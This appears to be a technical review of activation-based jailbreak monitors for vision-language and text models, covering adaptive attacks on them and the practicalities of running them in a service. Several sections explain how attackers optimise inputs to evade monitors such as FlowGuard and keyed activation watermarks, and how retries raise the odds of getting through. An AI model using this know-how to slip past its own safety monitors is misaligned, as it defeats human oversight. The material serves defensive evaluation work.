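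In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) call an attack adaptive if the attacker creates or selects it using the scores or decisions of some version of the monitor. By this definition, rewording a request after every refusal isn't adaptive, because the refusals come from the model rather than the monitor. The attacker's version of the monitor doesn't have to be the deployed one. For example, Jiang and colleagues published HiddenDetect's 20 refusal words and the 12 prompts used to choose its layers, so anyone running the same open model could rebuild the monitor except for the operator's threshold.

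The high detection scores of VLM monitors come from attacks that were not designed to evade them. Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on fixed sets of prompts, such as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which require no access to the model's parameters. Other teams later tested it on pixel attacks. The HiddenDetect paper contains no adaptive test and acknowledges that some adversarial inputs may still evade detection.

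Gan and colleagues tested the JDJN detector on FigStep, JailBreakV and JAMLLM, the last of which optimises pixels using the model's gradients. Their main text reports no adaptive test, in which the attack would also target the detector. Their threat model specifies what the defender can access but not what the attacker knows about the detector.

Liang and colleagues included two gradient-based attacks in their tests of LoD. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* sets a goal for RCS to generalise to attack strategies absent from its training data, and the RCS test set includes pixel attacks. These results show how the monitors cope with attackers who target the model, but even an attack that is new to a monitor may not be aimed at it.

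### Do the attacker's two aims conflict?

An adaptive attacker needs a harmful answer from the model and activations that look normal to the monitor. The attacker can get both unless the changes that hide the request from the monitor also stop the model from answering it, which would make the monitor hard to evade.

The earlier request, with hidden state $(1.0, 0.2, 0.5)$, scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.4. To avoid being flagged, the attacker has to lower the score by a little over 0.25. The smallest change to the hidden state that achieves this has a length of about 0.25, while the state itself has a length of 1.14. A real hidden state may have some 4,000 numbers, and a linear probe restricts it along only one direction. The attacker can't set the hidden state directly and has to find an input that produces the change, which is easier with pixels than with text.

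Jailbreaking the model conflicts with evading the monitor if the model can't produce a harmful answer without the signal the monitor reads. For HiddenDetect, the two aims seem to coincide, because any jailbreak that moves the model away from refusing also lowers the monitor's score, even if the attacker doesn't know about HiddenDetect.

JDJN uses the entries of the hidden state that help a jailbreak succeed, so an attacker who suppresses them to evade detection should also make the jailbreak less likely to work. Gan and colleagues tested this on 500 successful JailBreakV attacks by switching off these entries in one layer at a time. The probability that the model answered "Sorry" rose from about 0 to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.26 and 0.46 on LLaVA. It stayed at 0.005 or less when they switched off random entries, even five times as many. Suppressing the entries therefore weakens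 the jailbreak, but only partly, since "Sorry" remained the less likely outcome. Different attacks also rely on partly different entries, so an attacker might find a jailbreak that relies on entries the detector gives little weight.

Bailey and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks on text models can often evade the monitor and still succeed, as Aremu and colleagues note. For VLMs, *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (2024) describes a trade-off between an attack's stealth and its success. However, the detector in that paper looks for irregular randomness in the image data and doesn't use activations, and many techniques could get around it, according to the paper.

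### FlowGuard compares three predictions

A more direct test comes from Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*. Their detector, FlowGuard, uses the model's output probabilities and not its hidden states. It runs the model three times, with the question alone, with the image and a neutral prompt ("Describe this image"), and with the image and question together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer. Call these distributions $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$. FlowGuard calculates four numbers from them:

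$$U_v = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{mm} \parallel P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{mm} \parallel P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \text{JSD}(P_t \parallel P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm})$$

The KL divergence in $U_v$ is large when the joint prediction favours tokens that the question alone made unlikely, which suggests that the image has a strong influence. $U_t$ measures the question's influence in the same way. The redundancy $R$ is high when the image and the question lead to similar predictions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of disagreement between 0 and 1. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. The synergy $S$ is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with only one.

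These invented predictions for a vocabulary of four tokens show how the numbers behave:

| | Inputs that fit together | Inputs that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 |
| Image alone | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| $U_v$, $U_t$ | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $R$ | 0.94 | 0.80 |
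| $S$ | 0.88 | −0.25 |

In the second case, the model becomes less certain when it receives both inputs, so the synergy is negative. Yeon and colleagues expect attacks to produce this kind of pattern. They regard each number as ambiguous by itself and use all four together.

FlowGuard is a one-class detector trained on 10,000 harmless image-question pairs from VQAv2, a general dataset of questions about images. It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. FlowGuard flags an input when its score exceeds 0.5.

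Yeon and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if FlowGuard let it through and the model then gave a harmful answer. As a comparison, they trained the same kind of outlier detector on the model's final-layer hidden states. These are the attack success rates for MM-SafetyBench requests on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Attack | No defence | Hidden-state outliers | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many faked dialogue turns (text only) | 58.4% | 41.6% | 14.2% |
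| FigStep | 84.0% | 39.4% | 7.2% |
| Qi and colleagues (pixel changes) | 51.0% | 32.5% | 6.1% |
| UMK (pixel changes plus a text suffix) | 96.0% | 52.8% | 8.7% |
| Words encoded as colours | 94.8% | 51.6% | 9.1% |

FlowGuard cut attack success rates from over 90% to below 15%, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter language model to which Yeon and colleagues had attached an image encoder (7.9% average attack success), and on GPT-4.1-mini, where it used only the 20 most likely first tokens (10.4%). The weak result for hidden states applies to one simple detector at one layer. Trained probes, or an outlier detector at a middle layer, might do much better.

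### FlowGuard against an attacker who knows it

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew how FlowGuard worked and had the model's gradients. The attack minimised the usual jailbreak loss plus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for the distance between the input's four numbers and their average over harmless inputs. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on stealth:

| Stealth weight $\lambda$ | Harmful answers | Anomaly score | AUROC |
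|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1.0 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10.0 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

Without a stealth penalty, almost every attack worked on the model, but the inputs were easy to detect. A small penalty had little effect on the attacks' success rate and made detection only slightly harder. At a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, fewer than half the attacks drew a harmful answer, and FlowGuard was noticeably worse at separating attacks from harmless inputs. At $\lambda = 10$, FlowGuard did little better than guessing, but few attacks still worked.

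Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attack can't be both stealthy and successful. No setting combined a success rate above 50% with an average anomaly score below 0.5. However, an attacker who can retry doesn't need a 50% success rate. If 6.8% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about an even chance of at least one harmful answer. Attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, so the real chance may be lower.

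The middle settings matter most, but the table's averages don't show the attacker's actual success rate, which is the share of attacks that both produced a harmful answer and went unflagged. The harmful-answer column must include answers to flagged requests, since it reaches 94.5% where detection works best.

The AUROC does put a limit on how many attacks FlowGuard can have flagged. Suppose a threshold flags a share $t$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the harmless inputs. Every flagged attack scores higher than every unflagged harmless input, so

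$$\text{AUROC} \ge t\,(1 - f)$$

If the false-positive rate was the usual 2.4%, at least 20% of the attacks at $\lambda = 1$ passed FlowGuard, although the average score was well above the threshold. The same calculation gives minimums of 1% for $\lambda = 0$, 6% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 47% for $\lambda = 10$.

If harmful answers were equally common among flagged and unflagged attacks, at least 8% of all attempts at $\lambda = 1$ would have succeeded, compared with at least 5% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3% at $\lambda = 10$. The true figures could be lower if the attacks that still worked were the ones that looked most unusual, or higher because these are minimums. Yeon and colleagues tested no values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 10, where the average score falls below the threshold.

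The attacker in this test was also weaker than a real one might be. An isolation forest provides no gradients, so the attack penalized distance from the harmless average as a proxy for the detector's score. But an input passes FlowGuard with any score of 0.5 or less, and many harmless inputs pass despite being far from the average. The penalty therefore pushed the attack closer to typical harmless inputs than necessary, which may have made it less effective. An attack that used the forest's own score could stop moving towards those inputs as soon as it passed.

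In a second test, on 200 harmful requests, Yeon and colleagues optimised the picture and added text separately, so that each pushed the model towards the same compliant opening words. The attack succeeded in 86.4% of cases without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. The average synergy was −0.31, against +0.42 for harmless inputs. Agreement on the most likely first token evidently wasn't enough to make the full predictions look normal. But the attack never used FlowGuard's score, so Yeon and colleagues tested one guess about how to evade FlowGuard rather than searching for inputs that do.

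The FlowGuard results are only indirect evidence about activation monitors. A harmful answer has to begin with some token, so the attacker's success depends closely on the probabilities that FlowGuard measures. A probe on a middle layer, however, may measure something the model doesn't need for its answer. Even if the results firmly showed that evading FlowGuard makes an attack less likely to succeed, they wouldn't show that the same is true of evading a probe.

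### A monitor with a secret key

Another defence is to keep part of the monitor secret. This is hard with an ordinary probe, because an attacker who trains one on similar data is likely to find a similar direction. Inputs that evade the attacker's probe will then often evade the operator's too.

In activation watermarking, Aremu and colleagues instead use a secret key to generate a random direction $w$. They fine-tune the model so that its hidden states point towards $w$ while it writes a harmful answer and away from $w$ otherwise. An additional training term keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones. At each token of the answer, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and $w$. It averages these values with more weight on later tokens, where harm tends to be more explicit. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right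 angles, so a direction generated from the wrong key reveals almost nothing about $w$.

Aremu and colleagues tested this on the text model Qwen2.5-7B. They assumed an attacker who knows everything except the key and can't query the operator's monitor. The attack, AutoDAN, repeatedly rewrites the text in front of a harmful request. In its adaptive form, it also favours prompts that pass a monitor the attacker has built. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%:

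| Monitor | Ordinary AutoDAN | Adaptive AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Hidden-state probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The most relevant result for VLM monitors is that the probe without a key, which Aremu and colleagues modelled on the work of Jiang and colleagues, missed more harmful answers once the attacker had trained a similar probe. The guard models did slightly better against the adaptive attack, probably because the attacker practised on a different guard model.

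Ordinary AutoDAN works better against the watermark than the adaptive attack does, with 68% of harmful answers escaping detection instead of 37%, and an attacker is free to use either. If we take the more successful attack for each monitor, the watermark is still clearly the best of the four, at 68% compared with 88% or more for the others, but its advantage is smaller than the adaptive column suggests.

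The monitor's security depends on keeping its key secret, because an attacker who had the key could select prompts that always pass. Prompts selected to pass a monitor with one key passed monitors with other keys in 24% to 59% of cases. Selecting prompts against several keys at once helped the attacker little. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 passed four monitors with different keys, and 6 of those passed a fifth.

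Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor, which limits how an operator can use it. If the service blocks flagged answers, the attacker can learn the monitor's decision from each block. The watermark is therefore better suited to silent logging and later review. The operator also has to keep the fine-tuned parameters private, because anyone who had them could probably estimate $w$ by comparing the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers.

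The method may work with images because, like SafeProbing, it judges the answer, which is text. Developers would still have to show that the watermark appears when the harm comes from the picture, or from the picture and text together, and that harmless images don't raise the false-positive rate. Above all, they would have to measure how often attacks carry over from one key to another when the attacker can optimise pixels. AutoDAN searches through wordings by trial and error, but with images an attacker might be able to use gradients to find one that keeps the watermark weak under many keys.

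### What would make an adaptive test convincing?

A convincing test would give the attacker the model, the monitor and its threshold. For a keyed monitor, the attacker would get everything except the key. A separate test would measure the damage if the key leaked or the attacker could observe the monitor's decisions. Withholding only the key follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure when everything but the key is public. Aremu and colleagues adopt this principle.

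The attack should use the monitor's actual score. Where the monitor provides no gradients, as with FlowGuard's isolation forest, researchers should try more than one differentiable substitute, along with search methods that need only the score. They should also run ordinary attacks and report the most successful result for each monitor, since a failed adaptive attack may only mean that the optimisation was poor. They can check the attack by allowing more computing time or larger pixel changes. If the success rate doesn't rise, the attack is probably faulty.

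The main result should be the share of attempts that both produce a harmful answer and pass the monitor, at a threshold fixed in advance on harmless requests with images. Reporting the two rates separately isn't enough, because if 42 of 100 attacks produce a harmful answer and 20 pass the monitor, the number that do both could be anything from 0 to 20. Researchers should report this share for many closely spaced stealth settings, and state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether an alarm ends the attack. A 5% success rate is less of a threat from a user whose account is closed after one alarm than from someone with a thousand accounts.

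For VLMs, the attacker should be free to change the image and text together, including by splitting the harmful request between them. Human raters should check that the answers are still harmful and useful, because an attack that passes the monitor by making the answer vague has not succeeded. Ideally, a team with no stake in the monitor would design the attack.

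## What does it take to run such a monitor in service?

Few users of a real service attack it, so a monitor mostly handles ordinary requests. Checking each one takes a little computing time, but the bigger problem is that any of them can set off a false alarm.

### What the monitor reuses

For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 600 tokens, prefill takes roughly 5 trillion multiplications, with or without a monitor. A linear probe on the image tokens reuses the resulting vectors and needs only a few million more operations to average and score them.

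Zhang and colleagues timed a probe and two slower checks on one graphics processor, with one request at a time:

| Check | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on existing hidden states | 0.234 ms | 0.226 ms |
| Safety pass that reuses the model's cache | 45.27 ms | 31.84 ms |
| Separate safety pass | 95.82 ms | 223.41 ms |

The separate safety pass is a complete second run of the model with a safety instruction. During prefill, the model caches what attention needs from each token. The faster version keeps this cache for the photograph and question, so it processes only the added instruction.

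Handling many requests at once narrows the probe's speed advantage over the safety pass. With 32 requests at a time, Qwen3-VL's cached safety pass took 9.9 ms per request and the probe took 0.1 ms, so the probe was about 100 times as fast, down from 193 times. In a separate run, the probe added 0.36% to a 68 ms prefill. The probe used no less memory than the safety pass, because both use the same copy of the model, but a separate guard model would need its own memory.

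The checks timed here differ in how well they detect harm. On Qwen3-VL, the safety pass took longer than the probe but caught almost twice as many harmful cases on unseen MSSBench photographs. On SmolVLM2, the faster check also caught more harmful cases.

More elaborate detectors take longer. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports 638 ms for a forward pass of LLaVA-1.6-7B. KCD and MCD, the two versions of RCS, added 26 ms (about 4.0%) and 35.5 ms (about 5.5%). The small network that compresses the hidden state took most of the added time, while KCD's nearest-neighbour search took 4 ms. A network with about a million parameters should need far less than 20 ms, so better engineering could probably remove much of the delay.

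### Most alarms are false when harmful requests are rare

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common harmful requests are. If a share $\pi$ of all requests is harmful, and a monitor has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. In its test on unfamiliar attacks, KCD had a recall of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 10.1% on LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues' image-token probe had 29.9% and 2.2% on unseen MSSBench photographs. At those rates, a million requests would produce these results:

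| | KCD | Image-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 941 | 299 |
| Harmful requests missed | 59 | 701 |
| False alarms | 100,899 | 21,978 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.9% | 1.3% |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 90% of KCD's alarms would be right. With 1 harmful request in 1,000, over 99% would be false. At one minute per alarm, human reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check KCD's alarms from a million requests. The probe would create far less work for reviewers, but it would miss seven in ten harmful requests.

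Better recall can't solve this. Even if KCD caught all 1,000 harmful requests, 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half of its alarms to be correct, KCD could flag at most 0.094% of harmless requests, or about 1 in 1,060, which is less than a hundredth of its measured rate. An operator can reach such a rate by raising the threshold, but recall would fall.

### Checking alarms with a second monitor

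An operator can also use a cascade, in which a fast monitor decides which requests a slower one checks. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds. In confirmation, the safety pass checks only the requests that the probe flags, and the system raises an alarm if the safety pass flags them too. In screening, the safety pass checks the requests that the probe lets through, and either monitor can raise the alarm.

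These are the results for SmolVLM2 on unseen photographs, with recall first and the false-positive rate second:

| Set-up | VSCBench | MSSBench | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 34.9% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 6.7% | 0.2 ms |
| Confirmation | 4.2% / 0.0% | 16.9% / 0.0% | 44–63 ms |
| Screening | 20.6% / 3.6% | 23.4% / 1.1% | 202–203 ms |
| Safety pass alone | 10.1% / 5.4% | 26.0% / 3.3% | 223 ms |

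Across both models, confirmation reduced false positives to between 0.0% and 1.1%, but it always caught fewer harmful requests than the probe alone, because a harmful request has to trigger both monitors. If their errors were independent, recall on VSCBench would be 34.9% × 10.1% = 3.5%, close to the measured 4.2%. This calculation is only a rough guide, since the thresholds inside the cascade may differ from those of the monitors alone. SmolVLM2's safety pass flags so few harmful requests that it rejects most of the probe's correct alarms along with the false ones.

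The 0.0% false-positive rate is also imprecise, because the MSSBench test included only about a hundred harmless requests. About one time in twenty, a monitor with an actual false-positive rate of 3% would raise no false alarms on a hundred such requests. If the actual rate were 0.1%, confirmation on MSSBench would give 169 correct alarms and 999 false ones per million requests, so about one alarm in seven would be right. If it were 1%, fewer than one in fifty would be right.

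Screening lowered recall on VSCBench from 34.9% to 20.6%, although letting either monitor trigger the alarm should raise it. Recall probably fell because the two stages shared one 5% limit on false positives, so each needed a stricter threshold. Screening also saved little time, because the probe let more than 90% of requests through and the safety pass had to check them all.

Kramár and colleagues use a different rule for requests to Gemini that may involve cyberattacks. Their cascade uses the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the requests in between to a language model. The language model can catch a harmful request that scored just below the probe's own threshold, which confirmation can't do. Sending about 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade can't make up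 for a second stage that misses most of the harm. Flash missed only 8.6% of short attack prompts by itself, so this cascade had a much better second stage than SmolVLM2's.

### From a score to an alarm policy

A false-positive rate of 5% per check can mean false alarms in far more than 5% of tasks. An agent that operates a computer may take a new screenshot after every action, and the monitor then has to check each one. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

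$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate and runs ten independent checks during a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1%. Under the same assumption, the image-token probe's 2.2% rate gives 20%, and KCD's 10.1% gives 66%. Checks within one task tend to resemble each other, so the true figure may be lower. In general, it lies between the rate for one check and $n$ times that rate, where $n$ is the number of checks.

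*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe with a good AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. Gao ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of the agent's tools. After the agent received such a result, a probe predicted from the agent's activations whether it would carry out the planted instructions, with an AUROC of 0.922.

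Gao ran ten attempts at each case and chose a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%. The sample was small, with fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Treating ten attempts as one case is also a stress test, since an ordinary service might run each task once.

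The same paper works out how many harmless examples an operator needs before trusting a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless tasks. The chance that more than a share $\alpha$ of future harmless tasks will exceed it is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance at 5% or less, the operator needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log (1 - \alpha)}$$

This gives 59 tasks for a false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 3,200 for the 0.094% from the KCD example. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds with 264 to 343 harmless requests, which is reasonable for their 5% target but far too few for a service that needs a rate near 0.1%.

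The examples also have to be independent. Ten questions about the same photograph provide much less information than ten questions about ten photographs. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the procedure set no threshold. Meeting the minimum sample size does not guarantee any particular level of recall, and the limit on false alarms holds only if future harmless tasks resemble the ones in the sample.

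Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar gap in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, they covered part of each image with a black rectangle, which cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. On failed episodes with covered images, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. A method that compared the robot's planned movements under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

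The probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode when the pictures were unaltered. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from individual steps, and an episode has many steps. Warnings were active for only 2.63% of the time, but an operator who had to respond to each one would still be interrupted about three times per episode. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the robot also failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered pictures in the main test.

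Even the AUROC of 0.972 is probably higher than the probe would reach on new episodes. Training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The AUROC also fell to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. The probe predicts a robot's failures rather than harmful requests, but any monitor that checks a long series of images has the same problem with repeated alarms.

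### Keeping the monitor accurate after updates

A probe's weights fit one version of one model, and operators often change their models. They may quantise a model (store its numbers less precisely to save memory) or fine-tune it on new data. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the original versions of two text models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied the probes unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The fine-tuning updates used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model.

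| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.8–3.3% of tests | None |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning often damaged the probes far more than quantisation alone, which had little effect. The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of tests for probes that detect private information, 35.9% for harmfulness and 7.9% for a probe trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC again understated the practical loss. For harmfulness probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median recall at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

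New probes that Duan trained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the signal rather than erased it. In a further test, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. An operator should therefore retest the monitor after every fine-tuning, but may not have to collect new labelled examples.

Monitors for VLMs may need more upkeep than Duan's results suggest, because VLMs have more parts that can change. Replacing the image encoder or projector changes the image tokens even if the language model stays the same, and this could shift the scores of any monitor that depends on those tokens.

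### The same request can get different verdicts

Even without an update, the same input can produce slightly different activations, because rounding depends on how many requests the graphics processor handles together and how long they are. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only text inputs. The probes detected spam and positive or negative sentiment rather than harm.

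For probes on the last prompt token, changes in batch size and numerical precision altered 0.076% of verdicts. If the same rate held for a safety monitor, about 760 verdicts in a million would depend on the server's batch size and precision. These requests have scores very close to the threshold, so this matters much less than the monitor's ordinary errors.

Monitors that read the answer are less stable. A rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. In a common 16-bit format, two runs with different batch sizes were on different tokens in 25% of cases by the 20th generated token. The probes' verdicts changed 12.9% of the time where the tokens differed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched. Different verdicts may be correct for different answers, but the operator may then be unable to reproduce an alarm by sending the request again. Saving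 the answer and its score with every alarm avoids the need to reproduce it.

Khatri also warns that nearest-neighbour monitors are more sensitive to rounding. In the 16-bit format, the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 95% between runs. This would probably affect KCD little, because it uses the distance to the 50th nearest example, which hardly changes if two examples at nearly equal distances swap places.

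### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash from the input alone. The probe they selected performed about as well as a separate language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

They chose the threshold to account for the rarity of attacks, weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as the false-positive rate on legitimate security questions. At that threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack of this kind, the probe would raise 914 correct alarms and about 7,000 false ones per million requests. About one alarm in nine would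 be correct, which is far better than KCD's one in 108 but still low enough to justify sending uncertain cases to a second check.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks placed in long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, missed 3.0%. In VLMs, this approach may also keep image tokens from diluting the signal from a short question.

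Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because each additional token or window is another chance for one. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82.1% of long harmless inputs. The selected probe flagged only 1.2%, so the problem is avoidable, but a developer who adapted such a probe to images would have to test it on harmless inputs with many images.

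The selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The reported test data are all text: chats, coding requests, security questions and code repositories. The results are good evidence that activation probes can work in a large commercial service, but they don't show how well those probes would detect an attack in an image.
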